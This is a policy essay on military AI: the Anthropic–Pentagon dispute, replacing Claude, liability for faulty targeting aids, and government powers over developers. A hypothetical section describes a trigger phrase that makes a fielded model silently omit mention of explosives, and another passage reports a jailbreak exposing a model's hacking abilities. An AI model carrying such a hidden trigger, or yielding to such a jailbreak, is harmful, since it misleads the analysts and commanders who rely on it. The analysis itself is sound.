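The government's best reply is that Congress should fill gaps in the law. A company can rewrite its usage policy overnight, with no vote or hearing, so it is hardly more dependable at protecting the public. This is a persuasive argument about who should decide in the long run, but it is weaker for the years before Congress acts, when a narrow, public restriction may be the only limit.

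Anthropic also argued that developers know how their models fail. If Claude can't reliably choose targets, banning that use doesn't deprive commanders of a dependable tool, so the ban doesn't conflict with the fourth step. The government can answer that the Pentagon tests every model itself and that a clear warning would serve the same purpose as a ban. Similarly, a manufacturer can state a bridge's safe load, and a general can still decide to send a heavier tank across it in an emergency. The developer's expertise is a strong reason to require it to warn the government about a use, but a weaker reason to let it forbid that use.

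The case for Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons gets weaker as models become more reliable, so a ban based on unreliability should have a review date. But better models also make mass surveillance more effective, which strengthens the case for Anthropic's ban on it.

The last objection is that a seller may decline to sell, which nobody in the dispute really denies. Thayer wrote that a company may decline the government's business. Judge Lin noted in her March opinion, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that everyone agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The difficulty is timing, since a refusal before signing does the military little harm, but people could die if the company refuses once troops depend on the system.

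The problem would be harder if every leading developer refused the same use. The state would then lack the capability, even though each company had only declined a sale. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so their companies may not always be willing.

The fifth step is sound as a rule for buyers but much weaker as a duty on developers. The first four steps give the Pentagon a good reason to choose suppliers that accept every lawful use, but they don't show that a company has to become such a supplier, or that the government may punish it for refusing.

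### A dangerous flaw in a fielded model

Both positions create problems if a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model that troops are using. Suppose intelligence analysts use a model to summarize captured documents, and the developer discovers that a certain phrase makes it leave out any mention of explosives. The developer wants to withdraw the model immediately, but the analysts are using it to support an operation.

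Neither side alone has all the facts needed to make the right choice. The developer knows how the flaw works, while the command knows how many documents pass through the system and how badly the analysts would cope without it. If the phrase appears in one document in 5,000 and the analysts process 1,000 a day, the model will produce a dangerous summary about every five days. An enemy who learned of the phrase could put it in every document, which would make this estimate useless.

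If the state alone decides whether to withdraw a flawed model, the command can weigh the flaw against its need for the model, but only if the developer reports the flaw. The developer may hesitate to do so if it fears losing the contract. If the developer can withdraw the model on its own authority, it may leave analysts without a tool they urgently need before anyone in the government can check its reasons. A hacker or a disgruntled employee might also use a remote off switch.

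The technical arrangement also limits the developer's options. With a copy like the Pentagon's Claude, the developer can only warn the command and train a replacement, which the Pentagon must then test. With a service like OpenAI's, the developer might block the phrase within hours by adjusting a classifier, but NSPM-11 requires the government's approval if the change is material. Under the Washington court's ruling, a change can count as manipulation even if the developer meant well, so a developer that repaired the flaw without permission could in principle be designated a supply chain risk.

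The best arrangement would probably require the developer to report the flaw immediately and leave the decision to the command. The contract could approve some emergency measures in advance, such as blocking a known attack phrase or returning to an earlier tested version. For larger changes, a named official would have to decide within hours.

GSA's clause partly covers this by requiring contractors to report a security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it and then send daily updates. But three days is a long time in a military operation, and a flaw that nobody has yet exploited might not count as an incident.

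A government might also keep using the model despite the warning. Under this arrangement the developer would have to accept that decision, at least until the contract ended, which is uncomfortable if the people at risk are civilians who had no part in it. But a commander can be ordered to explain the choice to superiors and to Congress, while a company that secretly disabled a military system would be much harder to hold to account.

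### What it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best evidence so far of how hard it is to replace a frontier model. Civilian agencies moved first and fastest. On February 27 GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California. For staff who mainly used a chatbot, an agency only had to close one service and point them to another, though this doesn't show that they worked as well afterwards.

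Removing Anthropic's products from military systems took months. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove them from its systems and networks. On September 10 Michael said that the transition was about 90 percent complete and would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent). Even if the Pentagon met that date, it needed almost seven months, during a war and with the defense secretary's full attention. Michael didn't explain what the 90 percent measured. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10 percent could include the hardest ones.

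Maven was among the most important systems to use Claude, but Michael said it had switched to another model "months ago". Palantir could replace the language model and leave the rest of its platform in place.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong interest in calling the move a success. The Pentagon has published neither a comparison of error rates before and after the move nor its cost. A fair test would also compare models of the same age, since users may have preferred a newer model to an older one.

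The Pentagon could not replace Claude overnight, so it needed Anthropic's cooperation during the move. Hegseth had called the company a security risk, yet he required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a contradiction Anthropic pointed out in court. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help. An agency that wants to be able to leave a supplier should settle the terms of departure when it signs the contract, while both sides are still on good terms.

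It is unclear what happened to Anthropic's contracts. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled them, but in the California case the government argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Lin said Anthropic still had them because of her injunction. The accounts may differ because the Pentagon could stop using a model without formally ending every agreement that covered it.

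Contractors also have to stop using Claude to perform Pentagon contracts, but the limits of the ban are vague. National Law Review asks whether it covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and indirectly supports the work. Some contractors may remove all of Anthropic's products to be safe. Anthropic estimated that if the original measures returned in full, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense-related customers.

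The government still wanted Anthropic's technology after the designation. In April, a month later, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was removing Anthropic's other models at the time. Having several suppliers can protect the government against losing one only if another supplier's model can do the same job.

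## Who answers when the system fails

When control of a military AI system is divided, the consequences of a serious mistake fall on different parties. An officer may lose a command, a company may have to pay damages, and somebody has to find and fix the fault.

Command accountability means that officers answer to their superiors for what their units do, including things they did not personally decide. An officer may be reprimanded, removed from command or, for an offense such as dereliction of duty, court-martialed. Legal liability means that a court can make a person, a company or the government compensate the injured. The duty to investigate and repair falls on whoever can find out what happened and change the system, even if nobody was at fault.

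In October 2015 an American gunship crew mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The military investigated itself, disciplined 16 people and charged nobody with a crime. The government chose to make condolence payments to the families, who had no realistic way to sue it.

### What the directives require of commanders

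Under President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for certain obligations, all concerning privacy, free speech and other civil liberties. Small Wars Journal reads this as making commanders personally accountable, but the memorandum doesn't use the word "personally" or mention mistaken strikes. An officer's accountability for a strike comes from older military law and custom. The White House also specified that the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

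The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting, analyzing and repairing failures, but the public text never uses the term again. Unless the classified annex assigns this work to someone, the memorandum leaves it to each agency.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons covers strikes more directly. The deadline for updating it passed on September 3, 2026, and no new version seems to be public, so the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is still the best guide. Weapons with autonomous functions must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorize or operate them must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. If the software changes after a weapon enters service, the military has to test it again. The Pentagon has disclosed little about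 which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so it is hard to tell how strictly it applies these rules.

The directive may not cover a targeting aid, since a program that marks buildings on a map is not obviously part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This change would be sensible, because a missile that works correctly can still hit a school if the map labels the building wrongly.

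Commanders' role may also shrink. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes future systems, but a commander who only monitors a system has less control than one who starts each action.

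### Suing the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government when its employees carelessly injure them, for example by hitting them with a mail truck. But Congress made exceptions for the military's combat activities in wartime, for claims that arise in a foreign country, and for "discretionary" decisions, meaning those that involve policy judgment. The Supreme Court has also barred service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. The family of an Iranian civilian killed in a strike would therefore have no case under the act, and neither would an American soldier hit by mistake.

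Courts once held military officers personally liable for damages. In 1804, the Supreme Court ruled against a Navy captain who had seized a Danish ship on the Navy secretary's orders. Since 1988, federal law has shielded government employees from most negligence claims over their work. Such claims go to the government instead, but they fail in combat cases, which leaves the companies that supplied the system as the remaining possible defendants.

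### The government contractor defense

The leading case on supplier liability is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but couldn't get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, partly because the escape hatch opened outward and couldn't be pushed open against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

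The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment involves trade-offs that Congress had protected from lawsuits, such as safety against effectiveness in combat. If suppliers had to pay for the government's design choices, they would raise their prices and the Treasury would end up paying. The first two conditions ensure that an official actually considered the disputed feature. Without the third, a supplier might keep quiet about a danger to avoid losing the contract.

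A general-purpose model will usually fail the first condition. No official specified how GPT-5.6 should tell a school from a barracks, and OpenAI's engineers did not write out that behavior in detail either. Scalia gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer gets no protection. An agency that subscribes to a standard model is in much the same position as that officer.

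The defense could still cover particular behaviors, such as the low refusal rate that the Pentagon requested from OpenAI. If the resulting model helped with a request that the ordinary version would have refused, and someone was hurt, OpenAI could argue that the government had ordered that behavior. But it might have no defense if the model misread a photograph.

The second condition is easier to meet but proves little. A model that misreads two buildings in a hundred conforms to a contract that requires 98 percent accuracy. But an accuracy target resembles another of Scalia's examples, an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can provide that capacity and also include a safety feature required by state law, so it remains liable if it leaves the feature out.

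In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed these limits in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan set off a suicide bomb that killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the blast, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the man. Lower courts threw the case out because it arose from combat. Six Supreme Court justices ruled that the combat exception protects the government's own decisions, and that a contractor shares this protection only for conduct the government ordered or authorized. Fluor had allegedly broken the Army's instructions.

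An AI developer that runs its model as a service is more like Fluor, which worked for the Army day after day, than like Sikorsky, which delivered a helicopter. The developer makes many choices that the customer never sees, and it can be sued over them. The law firm Miller & Chevalier complains in *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* that the ruling weakens defenses that contractors have long had. In *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), Bloomberg Law expected contractors to reconsider their prices, as Scalia had predicted.

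Congress could change the rule by shielding contractors who do combat work, as it has already shielded those in the atomic weapons testing program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

A developer without this defense can still win the lawsuit, because the injured person has to prove that the developer was careless or the product defective, and that this caused the harm. A court can find a developer careless even if the developer followed industry practice. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo at risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that courts can already treat voluntary AI safety standards as evidence of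 reasonable practice.

Military secrecy can also block a lawsuit, because the government can refuse to release classified evidence and a court may then have to dismiss the case. The three dissenting justices in Hencely's case worried instead that lawyers would demand sensitive documents and question commanders about wartime decisions.

Foreign civilians have occasionally won such cases. In 2026 an appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI, according to *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*. That case concerned the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, so it is a weak guide to how a court would treat an unintended software error.

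### Whether a system card counts as a warning

Developers usually publish a system card with a new frontier model. It describes how they tested the model, what it can do and which risks they found. A developer might argue that the card satisfies the third condition, because anyone in the government could have read it.

No court seems to have decided whether a developer's model card counts as warning the government of a danger. The argument that it does should succeed if the card describes the danger that caused the harm, for example a tendency to mistake schools for barracks in pictures taken at a low angle. A general statement that the model makes mistakes adds nothing to what the government already knew. A card also covers only what the developer knew on the day of publication and chose to make public, so it would not warn of a problem that the engineers discovered a month later or that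 the developer left out for commercial reasons.

The card may also describe a different product from the one the military uses. The Pentagon uses military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, and further training can introduce faults that the public version lacks. When the Army gets a model through an integrator such as Palantir, the developer's warning may reach the integrator but not the Army. The developer's safest course is to send the program office a notice that identifies the affected version and includes an example of the failure, and to keep proof of receipt.

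A warning under the third condition protects only suppliers that also meet the other two conditions, which developers of general-purpose models often can't. Even so, the warning gives the developer good evidence against a claim of carelessness.

### Indemnification and warranties

The government can also agree to pay a contractor's losses. Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958, permits this for risks that a contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The head of the department or military service must approve the agreement. It normally covers injury and damage claims that the contractor's insurance does not, but excludes those resulting from senior managers' misconduct, as Sandia's 1949 contract did.

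This kind of indemnity works well for missile fuel because people can agree on what counts as an explosion. It is much harder to define the hazard of a model that does thousands of different jobs. A contract could cover "death or injury caused by a wrong target identification", but the government would probably not want to cover every bad answer. Neither the Pentagon nor the leading developers seem to have announced such an indemnity for a frontier model.

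If the government indemnified the developer, a family that cannot sue the government could sue the developer, win, and receive money that ultimately came from the Treasury. But the developer would have less reason to be careful. Kierans and colleagues describe a partial answer from civilian nuclear power, where a 1957 law caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. They suggest that caps could reward companies for meeting certified safety standards, though they acknowledge that a cap does not limit the damage itself. The Pentagon could similarly make an indemnity depend on prompt reporting of flaws.

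Under the warranty in the standard federal terms for commercial products, the seller promises that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, but generally does not pay for indirect losses. If a model fails, the government might get a repair or a refund, but the people in the building get nothing from the warranty. If the contract says only "AI services," the government may also have trouble showing that a mistaken label made the model unfit for the purpose described.

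### A school marked as a barracks

Suppose the military uses a targeting aid that labels buildings in drone images. The developer offers an updated model, and the program office tests both versions on 1,000 images.

| Images | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 schools | 19 | 12 |
| 980 other buildings | 931 | 958 |
| All 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 970 (97%) |

The office looks at the total and approves the update. Two weeks later, the new model labels a school as a barracks. An analyst accepts the label, a commander orders a strike, and children die.

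The commander is responsible for the strike. Investigators would ask whether the staff compared the label with another source, such as the military's list of protected sites. The analyst is responsible for following procedure, but deserves little blame if the procedure allowed two minutes per building and the office had announced that the new model was better.

The program office made the most avoidable mistake, since its own results showed that errors on schools had risen from 5 percent to 40 percent. The responsible official may face discipline. But a court would probably treat the choice of model as discretionary, and the combat exception would defeat the claim anyway.

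The developer could be sued, and it would probably fail the first of the Supreme Court's conditions because nobody specified how the model should recognize a school. If it knew of the problem and didn't disclose it, it would fail the third as well. If it didn't know, it could point out that the government had the evidence and used the model anyway. The integrator could also be sued, for instance if its software displayed the label without showing that the model's confidence was low.

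The military would investigate, and would need the developer's help to find out why the new model confuses schools with barracks. The military could return to the old version the same day if it had kept a copy, but it would normally need the developer to supply a corrected model.

Suppose instead that the developer ran the model as a service and changed it without telling anyone. The developer would have broken NSPM-11's rule on updates, if the contract included that rule, and its legal position would be close to Fluor's. The commander and the program office would have a better excuse, but the office should still explain why it had no routine check to detect the change.

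In another version, the developer finds the flaw after release, warns the program office and offers a repaired model. An official refuses it because retesting would take six weeks in the middle of an operation. The refusal might be reasonable if the office told every unit to check for schools by hand. If it told nobody, the commander would be relying on a label the government knew might be wrong. The developer could argue that any later strike resulted from the military's own decision, a situation in which the Supreme Court has said it would protect a contractor.

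| Party | Approved update | Unannounced change | Refused fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Answers for the strike and the checks before it | The same, with a stronger excuse | Depends on whether the warning arrived |
| Program office | Answers for misreading the test | Answers if it had no way to notice changes | Answers for the refusal |
| Developer | Open to a lawsuit, with some arguments | Most exposed | Best protected for harm after the refusal |
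| Treasury | No liability in court | No liability in court | No liability in court |

Victims are least likely to be compensated when the government refuses a fix, even though that is when it knows most about the problem. The official most at fault is safe from a lawsuit, and the developer has its best defense.

### Who investigates

The military has an interest in the result of any investigation into its own strike. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible for the Bagram bombing, and it had strong evidence of the company's poor supervision. But the Army itself had cleared the bomber to work on the base, knowing that he had once been involved with the Taliban. An investigation of a targeting aid could similarly put too much blame on the supplier.

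After a serious aircraft accident, the Air Force runs a safety investigation and a separate one for legal and public purposes. It doesn't use confidential testimony from the safety investigation to punish anyone. The same arrangement would suit AI, because engineers at the developer and in the program office would have less reason to hide what they knew.

Investigators also need to know exactly which model was running. The Pentagon already requires this for code that AI helps to write. Under rules in force since September 8, 2026, development teams must record the models and versions they used and stay fully accountable for the result, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A targeting aid needs a similar record for every label it produces, since the model may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

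### Does sharing responsibility leave nobody answerable?

Philosophers have worried about a "responsibility gap" since Andreas Matthias used the term in 2004 for machines that learn. People are normally to blame for harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice neither could predict, and senseless to punish the machine. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

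A targeting aid leaves the final decision to a person, but the number of organizations involved creates a similar problem. In the school example, the developer didn't choose the target, the program office saw better average results, and the commander trusted an approved tool. Each can honestly say that someone else was better placed to prevent the strike. Secrecy makes their accounts hard to check. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) draws on the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who describes a "double black box" in which government secrecy surrounds AI that is itself hard to understand. The Pentagon's refusal to name Maven's director is a small example of that secrecy.

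The usual reply is that commanders remain answerable for the tools they choose. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land but knows roughly how far shells scatter, and is answerable for firing them near a hospital. Using a tool whose errors nobody understands is also a choice, and arguably a worse one. On this view there is no gap in accountability, because it comes with command, whether or not the commander understands the software.

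The reply is persuasive when the commander has a real choice. But the Pentagon has put Maven in every combatant command and wants new models in service within 30 days, so a commander may have little say over which software the staff use. Officers also have little time, as American strikes on Iran reportedly averaged about one target every three minutes over four days. Many teams were working at once, so each had more than three minutes per target, but probably not enough to investigate every label. An officer who takes the blame in such conditions may be a scapegoat for people who made the important decisions months earlier.

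If senior officials require a tool and set the pace at which units must use it, they should answer for failures that a careful commander could not have caught. DiNapoli argues for meaningful human control of military AI. For a commander, that control would have to include the power to refuse a new version until the staff have tried it. A commander with that power can fairly answer for the tool because using it was the commander's choice.

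## Taking control without the developer's agreement

When Anthropic refused to drop its last two bans in February 2026, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Switching suppliers is not an option if no other company has a comparable model, or if officials think a model is too dangerous to leave in private hands. A government may then try to take control whether or not the developer agrees. It has five main ways to do so.

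| Step | What the government does | What it acquires | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Makes a company serve it first, or accept a contract | First claim on the service, and perhaps more say over uses | The weights, hosting, changes and most liability |
| Release restriction | Forbids the company to offer a model to some or all users | A veto over who uses the model | Everything else, including the lost sales |
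| Equity stake | Becomes a part owner of the company | A share of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them | The weights and daily operation |
| Temporary seizure | Runs the company for a limited period, then returns it | Hosting, changes, uses, costs and liability, for that period | Title to the weights, and a claim for compensation |
| Permanent nationalization | Becomes the owner for good | All the parts, including the weights | Compensation |

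Only seizure and nationalization make the government an operator. The United States took the three milder steps, or seriously discussed them, in 2026.

### The Defense Production Act

An order to an AI developer would most likely rest on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Its first title gives the president two powers, one much stronger than the other. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that officials regularly use the weaker one to give a defense order a priority rating, which puts it ahead of unrated work. If a cloud company's chips are fully booked, for example, a rated order from the Army goes ahead of a bank's unrated order. Under the stronger power, the president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary.

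Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth probably had the stronger power in mind when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic in February 2026. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two demands he might have made.

The first demand was for Claude without the contractual bans. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that it sold no such product to anyone. The regulations give Anthropic some support, because a company may normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms. However, the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government.

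The second possible demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in limits. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Defense Production Act does not clearly let the president order a company to make one. Anthropic could also argue that training decisions are speech protected by the First Amendment, a question courts have not settled. In a comparable case, the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and one judge refused because Congress had never granted such a power. The government's position would be stronger under the Defense Production Act, because that law exists to compel companies.

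A retraining order would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector could not easily tell whether engineers who objected to the task had done it as well as they could. An order for tanks is easier to check, since the inspector can count the tanks that leave the factory.

Nobody tested these arguments in court. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of the week in favor of the supply chain risk designation. Even a successful order would only have given the Pentagon more say over how Claude was used. Anthropic would still have owned Claude and trained its successors.

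Anthropic might also have had to pay for any harm. During the Vietnam War, chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange for the government under contracts backed by this act. They later settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses, then sought reimbursement from the government. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse the companies. A developer that receives a compulsory order should therefore ask for a written indemnity, though it would have little leverage to get one.

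Despite its long history, the act can also lapse, as most of it did for several weeks in autumn 2025. It was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it in a stopgap law that President Trump signed in early September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The new expiry date is December 11, 2026, based on the draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

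A House bill would extend the act to 2031 but limit use of its first title to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The limit might not restrain a determined president much, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are in force at any time.

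### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that a particular export needs a license. The department often uses these letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to named Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

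Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds both uses novel. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. The customer is a legal technology company with employees in Canada.

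The factual basis for the order was also disputed. Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that exposed its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique found minor flaws which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government never published its evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order because no such review was required.

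On June 26 Lutnick allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. A few days later he withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and address them, according to DW.

For 19 days, a government export control order kept almost everyone from using Fable 5, while Anthropic bore the cost of the shutdown. The order couldn't have made the government an operator, because an export control can stop a company from providing a system but can't make the company hand it over.

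The episode gave later requests more weight. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July 8 for approval of a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now effectively need a license, although Trump's executive order of June 2 had disclaimed a licensing requirement. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a rival of a company the president's family had invested in. The Center is a liberal group that often criticizes Trump, but the risk would exist under any president with an unwritten veto. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

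### Government shareholding

In spring 2026, senior officials talked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others about the government taking shares in AI companies. Trump said in June that the idea could become "a partnership with the American public" (Dolan, *Automatic for the people*). By July, Altman was proposing that each leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI was later reported to be seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make 5 percent of its shares worth $70 billion.

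The model for such a deal is the US government's 2025 purchase of 9.9 percent of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the government got no board seat, so it has no direct part in running the company. By December 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have given it any shares.

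A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders published on June 18 would give the government a much larger stake. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock. The shares would go into a public fund run by seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The fund would pay Americans a yearly dividend of 5 percent. If a company later issued more shares, even to its own staff, half of the new ones would go to the government. A company like Google would have to separate its AI business first, because the government would take shares only in that part (Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026)).

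The commissioners would vote the shares to block harmful decisions and push for better ones, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. With exactly half the votes, they could defeat any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. They might stop a developer from selling its model to a foreign army, but they couldn't order its engineers to fix a flaw. The company's managers would still do the work and be responsible for it.

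A golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions, would give the government narrower control for less money. Trump obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block the company from selling the weights or moving them abroad.

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization usually begins with shareholdings, subsidies and export controls, and that by this definition it has already begun in AI. That may be right about the direction of policy, but calling these measures nationalization is misleading. After a real nationalization, the public can expect the government to fix the model, but a 5 percent stake doesn't give the government that duty.

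A stake can even make oversight worse. The government regulates AI companies and buys from them, so as a shareholder it would lose money by punishing them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, which favors free markets, compares this to a referee with a stake in the teams. Kalash would limit the conflict by putting the shares in a separate fund with little or no voting power. This would protect the regulator's independence but remove most of the control that Sanders wants.

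### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no power to do this without authorization from Congress, and the companies got their mills back.

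Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Under that test, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes.

A president who seized an AI developer today would have a similar problem. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The 1948 draft law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses an order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. Its drafters had factories in mind, and a court might not accept that a language model is an article or that a data center is a plant.

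Judges would also find it harder to undo the seizure of a model than Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order, and he could return the mills in much the same condition. A government could copy a model's weights in hours. Even if a court ordered officials to delete every copy, they would still know what they had learned from the model.

Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for the private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. That holding would probably cover model weights, because companies keep them secret.

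Taking a whole company could be very expensive. At $1.4 trillion, OpenAI would cost about 46 times the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for all Defense Production Act programs in fiscal year 2027. Sanders' bill avoids this expense by calling the transfer a tax, but the companies would surely argue in court that it is a taking.

Temporary seizure is cheaper, though the government may owe more than rent. In the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner was owed payment for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. An AI developer could make the same claim if its business customers moved to a competitor while the government had its computers.

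### The railroads from 1917 to 1920

The federal government has at least once taken over a very large industry and later returned it. In the winter of 1917, with the country at war, freight cars were backed up for miles outside the eastern ports because the railroads would not coordinate their traffic. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads on December 28, under a 1916 law that allowed it in wartime. William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, ran them through a new agency, the Railroad Administration.

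Congress set the terms for government control of the railroads in March 1918. The companies kept ownership, and the government guaranteed them their average operating income from the three years before June 1917, roughly $900 million a year in total. The law also required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty.

McAdoo's agency decided what the trains carried and which routes they took, shared locomotives among companies, and ordered new ones to standard designs. It also took on liability. The Supreme Court ruled in 1921 that an injured person could not make a railroad company pay for harm done under federal control, since the government had been running the trains. The government had taken over nearly everything except ownership, judging by who hosts, changes, directs, pays for and answers for a system.

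The agency relieved the congestion within months, but it lost money. It raised wages for nearly two million workers and freight rates by about a quarter, and costs still grew faster than income. Federal control cost the Treasury roughly $1.1 billion over 26 months. The owners got their railroads back on March 1, 1920, under a law that guaranteed their income for six more months. That guarantee cost about another half a billion dollars. Officials then spent years settling claims, including many over how well the government had maintained the track and equipment.

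The takeover worked as well as it did because Congress had authorized it, the terms of payment were clear, and the workers stayed. A government could create the same three conditions for AI, but keeping the workers would be the hardest.

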